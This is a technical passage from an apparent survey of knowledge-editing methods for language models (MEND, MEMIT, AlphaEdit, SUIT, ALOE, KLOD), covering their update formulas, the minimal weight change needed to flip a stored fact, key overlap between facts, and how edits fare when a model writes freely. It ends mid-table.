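A gradient step therefore has the same form as ROME's update, one column times one row. A step of size η changes the output for any other key k₂ by −η(kᵀk₂)δ. This change depends on the dot product of the two keys, whereas ROME's depends on their whitened similarity. So a plain gradient step also affects keys that overlap with the edited one only in directions that many keys share.

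MEND changes both vectors. For each token, a small network takes k and δ and returns new vectors k̃ and δ̃, and the edit is

W′ = W − α × (sum of δ̃k̃ᵀ over tokens).

The vector k̃ determines which keys the edit affects, and δ̃ determines what it adds to their outputs. The network could in principle learn a correction like ROME's C⁻¹, but the design doesn't require it. Working with the two vectors instead of the full gradient also makes the network small enough to train. For a d × d matrix, even a linear map from the full gradient to a rank-one update would need 2d³ weights, or about two trillion when d is 10,000.

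Each training example for MEND has an edit, a rewording of its prompt and a random unrelated prompt. Mitchell and colleagues apply the edit and then adjust the editing network to reduce

0.1 × (−log p(new answer | reworded prompt)) + (KL divergence between the original and edited model on the unrelated prompt).

The editing network starts as the identity function, so its first edits are ordinary gradient steps (on rescaled inputs). In a small GPT model, edit success fell from 86% to 27% when the editing network started from random weights instead.

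In GPT models, MEND edits six MLP matrices in the last three blocks. Mitchell and colleagues tested it on GPT-J with about 68,000 Wikipedia passages. Each edit had to make the model continue a passage with a particular ten tokens. They measured success by the model's top answer, including on shortened versions of the passage. Success was 88% for MEND, 80% for fine-tuning and 1% for KnowledgeEditor. They suspect that KnowledgeEditor's rank-one mask and offset hold too little information for answers of this length.

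A trained editor can keep an edit from changing other answers only if its training examples cover them. After Mitchell and colleagues edited a T5 model to say that Opel makes the Astra, the model also named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf. They concluded that random unrelated prompts are too easy as training examples, so the editor doesn't learn which answers to leave unchanged.

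### Solving for many facts together

To make several edits, MEND computes an update for each and adds the updates together. In a small question-answering model, success fell from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125 edits made at once. One problem is that MEND computes each update without regard to the others, so one update can disturb the keys of the others.

MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, solves for all the edits jointly. ROME requires the matrix to return one new value exactly. MEMIT treats the new facts like the old ones, as pairs of keys and values to fit as closely as possible. Let K₀ and V₀ hold the old keys and values, and K₁ and V₁ the new ones. MEMIT looks for the matrix W′ = W + Δ that minimises

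‖W′K₀ − V₀‖² + ‖W′K₁ − V₁‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

(W + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ.

As in the derivation of ROME, we assume that the old matrix already fits the old pairs, so WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ. Subtracting this leaves

Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ.

Now write C₀ for K₀K₀ᵀ and R for V₁ − WK₁, the gaps between the values we want and the values the layer now gives. Then

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

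Meng and colleagues estimate C₀ from sampled keys, as in ROME, but multiply the average by a constant λ, which they set to 15,000 for GPT-J. A larger λ gives more weight to the old keys.

The formula is easier to understand for a single fact with key k and gap r. It then closes only part of the gap:

Δk = r × q/(1 + q), where q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, q was 1.25, so MEMIT would close 1.25/2.25 of the gap, or about 56%. The layer would output (1, 2.11), whereas ROME's update gives exactly (1, 3). Multiplying C₀ by ten would reduce MEMIT's 56% to 11% but leave ROME's update unchanged. Meng and colleagues saw the same trade-off in GPT-J, where raising λ protected neighbouring facts better but lowered efficacy and paraphrase scores, and the combined score peaked at a λ of around 10,000. They also suggest that ROME generalises better than MEMIT when there are only a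 few edits because its constraint is exact.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, because Meng and colleagues expected smaller changes to each matrix to do less damage. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8.

1. For each fact, find a vector z for the last subject token at layer 8 that makes the model give the new answer. This takes 25 steps of gradient descent, and the change from the current vector h may be at most three quarters of h's length.
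2. At layer 3, set the target values so that the layer adds a sixth of the gap z − h. Compute Δ for all the facts together, and update the matrix.
3. Run the model again to get the new keys and the remaining gaps.
4. At layer 4, aim for a fifth of what remains, at layer 5 a quarter, and so on, until layer 8 aims for all of it.

If every layer hit its target exactly and nothing else changed, each would contribute a sixth of the total. MEMIT can split the change across layers because each one adds its output to the same running vector. Recomputing the gap also lets later layers make up for some of the shortfall in earlier ones. In tests, editing more layers improved efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores. This design let Meng and colleagues install 10,000 facts in GPT-J at once, though MEMIT still balances the new facts against the old ones and can lose some accuracy on either.

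### Writing only where preserved keys are absent

*AlphaEdit* removes part of this trade-off by allowing only updates that leave a chosen set of old outputs unchanged. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) describes the method and repeats its experiments.

Let K₀ hold the keys to preserve. Its null space, in the sense used here, is the set of all directions at right angles to every one of these keys. Let P be the matrix that projects any vector onto that space. Then Pk = 0 for every preserved key k. If the update has the form ΔP, the new output is

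(W + ΔP)k = Wk + Δ(Pk) = Wk.

The preserved output stays the same however large Δ is. Within this restriction, AlphaEdit minimises the error on the new facts, plus the change it causes at the keys Kₚ of earlier edits, plus λ times the squared size of the update. The solution is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + λI)⁻¹.

This looks like MEMIT's formula, but without C₀, because P now protects the old keys. C₀ is MEMIT's term for preserving existing knowledge, so Suresh and Hariharan are not quite right that MEMIT has no such term. MEMIT penalises damage to old outputs, whereas AlphaEdit rules it out for the keys in K₀.

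In practice, the protection is only approximate. To compute P, AlphaEdit finds the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and keeps those whose eigenvalues are close to zero. A large sample of real keys probably has at least a small component in almost every direction, so requiring eigenvalues of exactly zero might leave no eigenvectors to keep. In the two-dimensional example, the old keys use both coordinates, so P would be zero and AlphaEdit could not edit at all.

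Suppose we add a third coordinate in which the old keys are never larger than 0.1, and treat it as unused. AlphaEdit can now write there, but an old key with 0.1 in that coordinate will still receive a tenth of any change made at a key with 1 there. If a new key lies almost entirely in the protected directions, closing its gap requires a large update, which the penalty on size discourages.

The theoretical guarantee also covers only the sampled keys. The model will process other subjects and contexts, and any change to the outputs for these also alters the input to later layers. Suresh and Hariharan note that AlphaEdit computes P once, from a fixed sample, and that the guarantee is of little use if the editor targets the wrong token or module. In their rerun on LLaMA3-8B, the neighbourhood score fell from 89.5% to 69.0% after 2,000 CounterFact edits, so the projection doesn't protect every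 fact one would want to keep.

### Restricting the key and value

AlphaEdit restricts the update but computes the key and the target value much as MEMIT does. SUIT, from Park and colleagues, keeps AlphaEdit's formula but computes those two inputs differently.

For the key, Park and colleagues collect the keys of 10,000 subjects and use a singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of their total squared length. These are directions that many subjects share, perhaps because their names are all proper nouns. If the columns of U are these directions, SUIT replaces k with

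k′ = k − UUᵀk.

Removing the shared part should make the edit less likely to affect other subjects.

For the value, SUIT changes the vector h at the last subject token in only two directions. Unit vector w₁ should raise the new answer's logit, and w₂ should support the original answer. The edit adds

(hᵀw₂ − hᵀw₁)(w₁ − w₂).

When w₁ and w₂ are at right angles, this swaps the components of h along them. For example, components of 1 along w₁ and 5 along w₂ become 5 and 1. SUIT is meant to weaken the original answer as well as strengthen the new one. However, the two directions are chosen only to give the new answer a high probability and to be at right angles to each other. The loss doesn't enforce the hypothesis that w₂ represents the original answer. Park and colleagues report that SUIT preserves other facts much better than AlphaEdit in LLaMA3, GPT-J and Qwen2.5, without losing editing performance.

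### Separating where an edit acts from what it writes

In all the methods so far, an edit affects other keys to the extent that they overlap with the row part of the update. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, train this part separately and put a threshold on it. They keep W as it is and add a second term to the layer's output:

new output = Wh + U g(h), where g(h) = φ(α ⊙ (Vᵀh̄ − τ)).

Here h is the input to the matrix and h̄ is the same vector scaled to length one. Each edit has an address in V, a write direction in U, a threshold in τ and a steepness in α. The function φ rises from 0 to 1 and is exactly zero for inputs well below the threshold, so the edit adds nothing to the output for those inputs. ROME's update adds at least a little to the output for almost every key.

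Li and colleagues first train the addresses to respond to rewordings of the edited request but not to unrelated prompts or other questions about the same subject. They then refine the addresses on vectors recorded while the model generates text, and set the thresholds. Finally, they compute the write directions for all the edits together, using a least-squares formula much like MEMIT's followed by up to 100 steps of gradient descent. Because the address comes from the full request, it can distinguish a question about a person's birthplace from one about their employer, which ROME's key cannot do.

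The tests of ALOE covered three models and three test sets, with 839 to 1,301 edits each. The model's answer to the edited request matched the target exactly in 95.5% to 99.9% of cases, and its answers to unrelated prompts almost never changed. But it gave the new answer on only 21.7% to 47.2% of rewordings. In one model, the average gate opening was 0.86 on the original requests and 0.06 on rewordings, so most of these failures came from gates that stayed shut because of the thresholds that protect other answers.

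Editors such as SERAC, GRACE and WISE store new facts in an external memory, and a separate mechanism uses that memory when a prompt seems related to those facts.

### Preserving the rest of the distribution

*KLOD* fine-tunes one W_proj matrix in the ordinary way but replaces the loss. The usual loss, −log p(new answer), keeps falling as the probability approaches one, so training continues to raise the new answer's probability even when it is already much more likely than any other answer. The usual loss also doesn't specify which other tokens should lose probability.

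KLOD's loss has three parts. With p for the probability of the next token of the new answer, the part that installs the answer is

max(0, log(0.85/0.15) − log(p/(1 − p))).

This is zero once p reaches 0.85. Another part removes the new answer's token from the distribution, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and penalises any difference from the original model. The last part penalises changes in the model's predictions at earlier positions in the prompt.

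In the Space Needle example, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.27 and "London" 0.003 before the edit. If KLOD raised "Paris" to 0.85 and kept the other tokens in proportion, "Seattle" would fall to about 0.04 and "London" to 0.0005. The margin would be about +3.0. KLOD would heavily penalize the weak edit in the earlier table, which raised "London" to 0.31. But it also keeps "Seattle" as the most likely alternative to "Paris", so it does not erase the original answer.

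After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct, KLOD scored 99.7% on the edited prompts and 44.8% on locality. LocFT-BF, a similar fine-tuning method with the usual loss, scored 99.8% and 1.9%. KLOD scored lower on rewordings (47.4% against 55.8%), but with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it scored higher on both rewordings and locality. The evidence that KLOD improves locality is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does worse on rewordings.

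### Comparing the methods

| Method | Weights changed | Data beyond the edit itself | What it explicitly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | One block or one matrix | None | Each weight's closeness to its old value |
| Knowledge neurons | About 3,000 in BERT-Base | Several wordings of the fact; neurons of related facts | Neurons shared by many facts |
| KnowledgeEditor | Several matrices | A training set of edits | Other predictions, during training |
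| MEND | Six matrices in GPT models | A training set of edits with rewordings | Outputs on random prompts, during training |
| ROME | One matrix | Sampled keys | Old outputs, on average |
| MEMIT | Six matrices in GPT-J | Sampled keys | Old outputs, on average |
| AlphaEdit | Several matrices | Sampled keys | Outputs for the sampled keys, and earlier edits |
| SUIT | Several matrices | Sampled keys, plus keys of 10,000 subjects | The same as AlphaEdit, plus directions shared by many subjects |
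| ALOE | None; adds two vectors per edit | Rewordings, unrelated prompts and other questions about the subject | All outputs for which the gate is shut |
| KLOD | One matrix | None, but needs the original model's predictions | Other tokens' relative probabilities on the edited prompt |

The number of weights an edit changes is a poor guide to how much it disrupts the model. MEMIT alters about 400 million weights in GPT-J, but its formula limits the effect on ordinary keys. Unconstrained fine-tuning of one block of BERT-Base changed at most about 7 million weights but ruined the model's other answers.

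The methods also differ in when they do their computing. MEND needs up to a day of training on one GPU before its first edit. Meng and colleagues found that it could then process 10,000 edits to GPT-J in 98 seconds, but at that scale the edits had almost no effect. MEMIT needs only the key statistics computed in advance, but it took 7.4 hours to process the same edits, mostly to find a target vector for each fact.

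## How large must the change be to reverse the preference?

An edit flips the preference once the margin of the new answer over the old one rises above zero, but most editing methods push it well past that point. The smallest sufficient change depends on how far the margin starts below zero and how steeply it rises as the weights change. Dividing that distance by the slope gives an estimate, which is accurate for tiny changes but much less reliable for changes large enough to flip a fact.

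### The flip criterion

Collect the weights that an edit may change into one long vector θ, and write m(θ) for the margin on a given prompt. Before the edit the margin is negative, and its absolute value is the gap that the edit has to close. In the Space Needle example the gap is 4.9. If Δ is a small change to the weights, then to first order

m(θ + Δ) ≈ m(θ) + gᵀΔ,

where g is the gradient of the margin, the list of its derivatives with respect to each weight. The preference therefore flips when

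gᵀΔ > gap.

The product gᵀΔ can't exceed ‖g‖‖Δ‖, and it reaches that value only when Δ points in the same direction as g. So any change that flips the preference has to be longer than

gap / ‖g‖,

and a change along g needs to be only slightly longer than this.

A fact with a large gap can still be easy to flip if its gradient is long. A fact with a gap of 5 and a gradient of length 10 needs a change of length 0.5, while a fact with a gap of 2 and a gradient of length 2 needs a change of length 1.

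The size of the change needed depends heavily on its direction. A single W_proj matrix in GPT-2 XL has about 10 million weights, and in a space with that many dimensions a random direction is almost exactly at a right angle to g. To first order, half of all random changes would move the margin the wrong way, and the rest would typically have to be about 3,200 times (the square root of the number of weights) as long as the best change to reverse the preference.

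### The smallest change to one matrix

Suppose the edit changes only one matrix W, and that this matrix affects the prediction only through its output at one token, the last token of the subject. Let k be the key there, and let u be the gradient of the margin with respect to the output Wk. By the same chain rule that gave the gradient for MEND, the gradient with respect to W is ukᵀ. Its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is ‖u‖‖k‖. The smallest change that closes the gap is then

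Δ = gap × ukᵀ / (‖u‖²‖k‖²), with length gap / (‖u‖‖k‖).

This is a rank-one matrix. For example, if the gap is 5, u = (3, 4) and k = (1, 2, 2), then the vectors have lengths 5 and 3, and the smallest change is ukᵀ/45, with length 1/3. It changes the output by Δk = (0.6, 0.8), which raises the margin by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. In a real prompt the matrix acts at every token, so the gradient is a sum of such products and can have a higher rank.

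Part of this result is exact. The smallest change to the matrix that shifts its output at k by a given vector r is rkᵀ/‖k‖², whatever the later layers do. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) generalize this to many inputs, proving that the smallest change is the matrix of required output changes multiplied by the pseudoinverse of the matrix of inputs.

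Suppose the output should change by r at key k but stay the same at a second key. If φ is the angle between the two keys, the formula gives the smallest weight change a length of ‖r‖/(‖k‖ sin φ). At 30 degrees, this is twice the length needed without protecting the second key, and at 6 degrees it is almost ten times. An edit that separates two very similar keys therefore needs a large weight change, even if the preference gap is small.

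ROME uses the weight change that least disturbs the old outputs, rather than the smallest change. It therefore replaces kᵀ with (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, which can make its update longer than the minimum. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the uncorrected update had length 1.41 and ROME's had length 1.65, though both produced the same new value. ROME also chooses r differently. The smallest flip moves the output along u just far enough to close the gap, while ROME searches for an output that gives the new answer a high probability.

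Evans and Tanner also prove a lower bound that needs no straight-line approximation. Suppose a change of length ‖Δ‖ can never move the vector of logits by more than L‖Δ‖. The difference between two logits then moves by at most √2 L‖Δ‖, so no change shorter than

gap / (√2 L)

can flip a preference between two single-token answers. But L has to cover the steepest slope anywhere in the region considered, so the smallest change that really flips the preference may be considerably longer than the bound.

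### How far past zero editors go

In practice, edits go well past the point where the preference flips. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) reports that unedited models gave the facts they knew an average probability of 0.39 in GPT-2 XL, 0.52 in Llama2-7B and 0.49 in Llama3-8B. After edits with EMMET, a version of ROME that handles many facts at once, the new answers had average probabilities of 0.98, 0.92 and 0.99. A probability of 0.98 means a margin of at least 3.9. With MEMIT, the averages were lower, between 0.65 and 0.77.

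Gupta and colleagues then stopped the search for the target value as soon as the new answer became the most probable token on every prompt used in the search. Each edit took 39% to 76% less time. The new answer's average probability fell to between 0.33 and 0.61 in eight of the nine combinations of editor and model, close to the probabilities the models assign to facts they learned in pretraining. In the ninth, MEMIT in GPT-2 XL, it fell to 0.14. MEMIT moves only part of the way to its target value, so a target that barely succeeds during the search may not make the new answer the most probable once the weights have changed.

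The search takes longer for some facts than for others. *MobiEdit* (2025), an editor designed for phones, therefore checks the model's response at regular intervals, such as every 20 steps, and stops once the model produces the new answer with enough confidence.

### Why an edit has to do more than flip its own prompt

An edit that only just flips the preference on its own prompt will fail wherever the key receives less of the change. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, work out how much more is needed. They assume that the edited layer reaches the prediction through a single attention layer, which copies information from the subject to the end of the prompt. If the edit changes the value at the subject by Δv, the vector at the end of the prompt changes by

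a W_V Δv.

Here W_V is the matrix that attention applies to what it copies, and a is the weight, between 0 and 1, that attention gives to the subject's token. Let w_new and w_orig be the vectors whose products with the final vector give the two answers' logits. Write ε₁ for the original answer's lead before the edit, which is the gap, and ε₂ for the lead we want the new answer to have afterwards. The edit then has to satisfy

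a (w_new − w_orig)ᵀ W_V Δv > ε₁ + ε₂.

This is the flip criterion with u = a W_Vᵀ(w_new − w_orig), except that the edit aims for a lead of ε₂ instead of zero. Since a is at most 1, Yan and colleagues leave it out and state the condition as a lemma:

(w_new − w_orig)ᵀ W_V Δv > ε₁ + ε₂.

Under their assumption, every successful edit meets the lemma's condition, but an edit can meet it and still fail. Suppose the gap is 5, the left side is 10, and attention gives the subject's token a weight of 0.25. The margin then rises by only 2.5, half of what a flip requires, although the condition holds for any ε₂ below 5.

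In a real model the condition isn't strictly necessary either. The edited vector also passes through later MLPs and several attention layers, which can strengthen or weaken its effect. The proof treats the attention weight as fixed, but that weight depends partly on the edited vector.

The lemma needs a value for ε₂. If the two answers were the only possible tokens, a lead of ε would give the new answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−ε)). A probability of 90% means odds of nine to one, so ε = ln 9, or about 2.20. Yan and colleagues give 2.30, which is ln 10 and corresponds to about 91%. This difference hardly matters in practice, but other tokens also take some of the probability, so reaching 90% requires a lead of at least 2.20 and possibly more.

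Later lemmas extend the condition to other keys. After a ROME edit, a key k receives s(k) times the change, where s(k) is its whitened similarity to the edited key. If the later layers respond in the same way on both prompts, the margin's shift scales by the same factor. A rewording therefore flips only if

s(k) × (shift on the edited prompt) > gap on the rewording.

An unrelated prompt should keep its answer, so the shift there must stay below the lead of its correct answer. Yan and colleagues express these conditions as a minimum similarity for rewordings and a maximum for unrelated keys. They derive the maximum by assuming that the change points in the most harmful direction, so an unrelated prompt whose key exceeds it may still keep its answer, although they state the limit as a requirement in the lemma.

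Suppose the gap is 5 on the edited prompt and on all its rewordings, and an edit shifts the margin on its own prompt by 8, from -5 to +3. The new answer is then about 20 times as probable as the original one on that prompt. The table shows the effect at other keys for this edit and for a stronger one that shifts the margin by 12.5.

| Whitened similarity | Shift from the weaker edit | Final margin | Shift from the stronger edit | Final margin |
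|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | +3.0 | 12.5 | +7.5 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | +2.2 | 11.3 | +6.3 |
| 0.625 | 5.0 | 0 | 7.8 | +2.8 |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | −1.8 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | −3.4 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

A rewording with a similarity of 0.4 keeps the original answer after the weaker edit, because it would need a similarity above 0.625 to flip. The stronger edit brings it to the point of flipping, but only by making the new answer about 1,800 times as probable as the original one on the edited prompt. The stronger edit is also more likely to change answers that should stay the same. For example, if "Seattle" leads "Paris" by 2 on a prompt about another Seattle landmark with a similarity of 0.2, the weaker edit shifts the margin by 1.6 and doesn't change the answer, while the stronger edit shifts it by 2.5 and flips the answer to "Paris".

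### How similar are the keys in practice?

Yan and colleagues measured these similarities at layer 5 of LLaMA-2 7B for 100 CounterFact records. They compared each subject's key with its keys under three kinds of change:

- ten other names for the same subject, written by GPT-4o-mini, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia";
- ten random orderings of the subject's tokens;
- the original prompt combined with 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text.

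Each result was divided by the subject's similarity to itself, so an unchanged key scores 1. Other names and shuffled tokens generally scored below 0.4, and some scored no higher than random keys. With the long unrelated text, the similarity ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

The low scores come from changing the subject's name. Rewording the question after the subject has no such effect, because it leaves the key unchanged. Even so, ROME's new answer was the top answer on about 61% of prompts with rephrased subjects. If the linear account is roughly right, many of those edits must have shifted the margin on the prompts used to make them by well over twice the gap. Consistent with this, Yan and colleagues found that ROME's edited values were much longer vectors than the originals.

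The opposite problem is that unrelated subjects can have similar keys. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for the keys closest to that of each CounterFact subject, leaving out passages about the subject itself. For Michael Jordan, the closest match was at the word "Kobe" in a passage about career assists in basketball, presumably about Kobe Bryant. For the BMW Z3, it was in a passage about a Toyota Celica in a race. Many of these pairs make sense, since it is useful for a model to process two famous basketball players in similar ways, but editing a fact about one may also change facts about the other.

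The size of the effect is unclear. The score of 3,898.8 for Jordan and Kobe is the raw product kᵀC⁻¹k*. To find what fraction of an edit to Jordan reaches Kobe, we would have to divide that score by Jordan's similarity to himself, which Yan and colleagues don't report for these pairs. They also picked the closest matches from a very large sample, so the examples show that collisions exist but not how common they are.

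Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived the same ratio s(k) in *Knowledge in Superposition* and computed it for pairs of facts in GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama models, which gives a better idea of the whole distribution. In every layer they examined, the values of s(k) were concentrated around zero but had heavy tails, so most pairs of facts would barely affect each other, while a few would interact strongly. They attribute this overlap to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so can't keep them all at right angles. The overlap was smaller in larger models.

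The ratio isn't symmetric, because its denominator depends on which key the edit targets. In the two-dimensional example, an edit at (1, 1) produced 0.8 of the change at (1, 0), but an edit at (1, 0) would produce the full change at (1, 1).

### How far does the linear estimate hold?

The output of the edited matrix is exactly linear in its weights, so s(k) correctly describes how the layer's output changes at a fixed key. The margin isn't linear in that output, partly because the model rescales its vectors to a standard length before computing the logits. Suppose the final vector is (−3, 4), the margin is its first coordinate after rescaling to length 5, and an edit adds t to that first coordinate before rescaling. The margin starts at −3 and initially rises by 0.64 per unit of t, so the linear estimate puts the flip at t = 4.7. The preference actually flips at t = 3, when the first coordinate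 reaches zero, and the margin stays below 5 however large t becomes.

In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested the linear estimate on flips in the opposite direction, where further training makes a model lose a correct answer. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. For each fact, they tracked the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable of three alternatives.

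To measure the slopes, they shifted the trained weights slightly forward and backward along each of eight directions derived from the gradients of the margins. After each shift, they repeated the training run and recorded the change in the margins. They then used the slopes to predict the effect of new, random combinations of the eight directions. Across six models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.974 to 0.998. With random directions instead of gradient-based ones, the correlation was only 0.057, because the effects were smaller than the numerical noise in the model's arithmetic.

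The linear estimate is excellent for small changes, but it may not hold for changes large enough to flip a fact. In Qwen3-0.6B, Su and Zhang had checked the estimate for changes of length up to 0.080, and at that length its relative error was already 37%. The median fact had a margin of 0.71 and a slope of 0.50, so by the gap-over-gradient rule the preferred answer would flip after a change of length 0.71/0.50, or about 1.4, which is about 18 times the largest change they had checked. This distance is an extrapolation from a slope measured close to the starting point, and the real distance could be shorter or longer.

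Su and Zhang also made five predictions from the linear model before testing them on new data, and all five failed. For example, one statistic had ranked facts by prediction error with a correlation of 0.639, but the correlation was only 0.075 on a new set of facts.

They had more success in identifying facts that were safe. They calculated how far changes in the slopes during training could move the margin, and compared this with the margin's distance from a boundary just above zero. For 1,436 facts the possible movement was smaller than the distance, and the model forgot none of them in any test run. Most of the other facts survived too, so the comparison is better at identifying safe facts than facts that will flip.

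These experiments trained low-rank additions to many layers with plain stochastic gradient descent, so the numbers don't transfer directly to a ROME edit. The numbers also don't carry over to fine-tuning with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step. Doubling the initial shift roughly doubled its effect throughout the run with plain gradient descent, but only for about the first ten steps with Adam.

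ROME avoids part of the problem by rerunning the later layers and computing a new gradient at each step of its search, so it can reach a flip that a single linear step would misjudge. But it does this only for the prompts used in the search. Whether the preference also flips for a reworded prompt still depends on how the later layers respond to a partial change, so the required similarity of 0.625 in the example is a rough guide.

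### Are high-probability facts harder to flip?

The gap that an update must close grows with the probability of the original answer, but usually not by much. Raising that probability from 0.27 to 0.90 adds only 1.2 to the gap, whereas lowering the new answer's probability from 0.002 to 0.00002 adds 4.6. Among facts that a model knows, differences in the gap may therefore come mostly from the new answer's probability.

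Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, found evidence that fits this. Using 2,000 CounterFact records per model, they compared the new answer's negative log-probability before and after the edit. A positive correlation means that answers that were less probable before the edit tended to remain less probable after it.

| Editor | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
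|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.482 | 0.158 | 0.204 |
| LoRA | 0.236 | 0.324 | 0.203 |
| ROME | 0.288 | 0.259 | 0.062 |
| MEMIT | 0.640 | 0.486 | 0.076 |

All twelve correlations are statistically significant, but their sizes vary widely. The starting probability accounts for about 41% of the variation in the result for MEMIT in GPT-2 Large (a correlation of 0.640), but less than half a per cent for ROME in GPT-J (0.062). When Ge and colleagues used the original answer's probability instead, they found no significant correlation.

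The pattern depends on when the editing method stops. The correlation would be exactly 1 if every edit added the same amount to the new answer's log-probability. If edits instead continued until the new answer reached a fixed probability, its final probability would not vary, and there would be nothing to explain. ROME's search is closer to the second case, so a hard fact may take more steps or a larger change and still count as a success. The models are small and old by current standards, and the weak results in GPT-J, the largest of them, give little reason to expect a strong effect in newer ones.

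Ge and colleagues also built a set of 198 edits that change a thing's category. Some were fairly specific, such as making a British Shorthair a kind of dog, and others were more abstract, such as making a cat a kind of plant. The new answers in the abstract edits started with lower probabilities. In the two GPT-2 models, the correlations for fine-tuning and LoRA rose to between 0.856 and 0.893, but ROME's were at most 0.167. So how much a low starting probability hinders an edit depends heavily on the editing method.

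Putting a false statement in the prompt is a simpler test, because no optimiser runs until the model prefers the new answer. *LMEnt* (2025) describes such a test on versions of a model saved during pretraining, with prompts like "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The earliest version gave the false answer in 58% to 78% of cases. After about one pass through the training data, the model became less likely to give the false answer for facts whose subject and original answer had often appeared together. This supports the intuition about well-learned facts. But the model also became less likely to give the false answer when the subject had often appeared with that false answer, which a simple account based on the gap wouldn't predict.

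Well-known facts aren't necessarily safer when an edit targets something else. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to install false facts in four models with 2 to 31 billion weights, then checked other facts that the models had previously answered correctly. They called a fact popular if many facts in their collection shared its answer. Popular facts became wrong more often than rare ones in all four models. The study didn't measure margins, so popular facts may not have larger ones, or they may have larger margins but overlap more with the facts being edited.

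With ordinary training, teaching a model an improbable answer can also cause more side effects. In *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, each containing a keyword such as "vermilion". If the keyword's probability in its text was below about one in a thousand before training, the model started using the word in unrelated sentences on the same theme. For example, after learning that people associate joy with vermilion, a model also described polluted water as vermilion. This happened very little when the keyword's initial probability was above that threshold.

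The effect of the gap is easiest to see when no answer is wrong. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked three Qwen3 models for a number in a given range and looked for single MLP neurons that influenced the choice. They changed the neurons' activations, not the weights. With a range of 1 to 40, setting one neuron to zero raised the share of replies of 17 from 2% to 77% in Qwen3-4B, on wordings they had not used to find the neuron. In the other two models the share rose from 0% to 69% and from 15% to 95%. Zeroing a neuron at every token has the same effect as deleting its column of W_proj, so a very small weight change could also redirect the choice.

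In a separate experiment with the range 1 to 30, Huang and Liu increased the same Qwen3-4B neuron's activation by a fixed amount on 18 prompts. The log-probability of 17 fell relative to that of 15 on every prompt, by a median of 0.28. A shift of that size would barely reduce the Space Needle's gap of 4.9, but on one prompt where the probabilities of 17 and 15 were close, the increase changed the model's answer from 17 to 15. Estimating each prompt's response from the other 17 prompts removed 89% of the error in predicting the new probabilities, but did not predict the one change of answer. On another, held-out prompt, the neuron still shifted the probabilities in the same direction, but the model answered 17 every time.

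## Does the model give the new answer when it writes freely?

After most edits, the new answer is far more probable than the original one on the edited prompt, but the model often doesn't write it when a user asks the question. To do so, the model has to generate the whole answer, continuing from the words it has already written, in whatever context the question appears, and then stop.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. Their test set, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three ordinary question collections: 11,313 from TriviaQA, 4,326 from SimpleQA and 3,610 from Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. GPT-4 marked the subject of each question, which editors like ROME need, and reworded the question. One question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. The answers are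 true, and Yang and colleagues tested each model only on the 10,000 to 13,000 questions it had got wrong, so a successful edit on QAEdit corrects an error, unlike one on CounterFact.

They tested six editors on Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, restoring the original weights after every edit. Four change existing weights: MEND, MEMIT, ROME (with its key-averaging bug fixed) and FT-M, a form of constrained fine-tuning that trains on every token of the answer. The other two, GRACE and WISE, use external memory.

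### The same edits under two scoring systems

Yang and colleagues scored every edit twice, once with a conventional evaluation that follows earlier editing papers and once with a realistic one that follows normal practice in question answering. The two evaluations differ in four ways.

| Choice | Conventional | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The question alone, exactly as in the edit | A short instruction, then the question |
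| Generation | Teacher forcing | The model continues from its own tokens |
| Length | Cut to the length of the target answer | Runs until a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker |
| Score | Share of tokens that match the target | GPT-4o-mini judges the answer right or wrong |

Average reliability (the score on the edited question itself) was much lower when the model wrote freely than under conventional scoring. It fell from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE, and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. Harder questions can't explain much of the drop, because the editors did as well on QAEdit as on zsRE under conventional scoring.

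The averages hide large differences between editors. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, which the available version of MEND can't edit.

| Editor | QAEdit, conventional | QAEdit, realistic | zsRE, realistic | CounterFact, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 56.0 | 70.6 | 91.6 |
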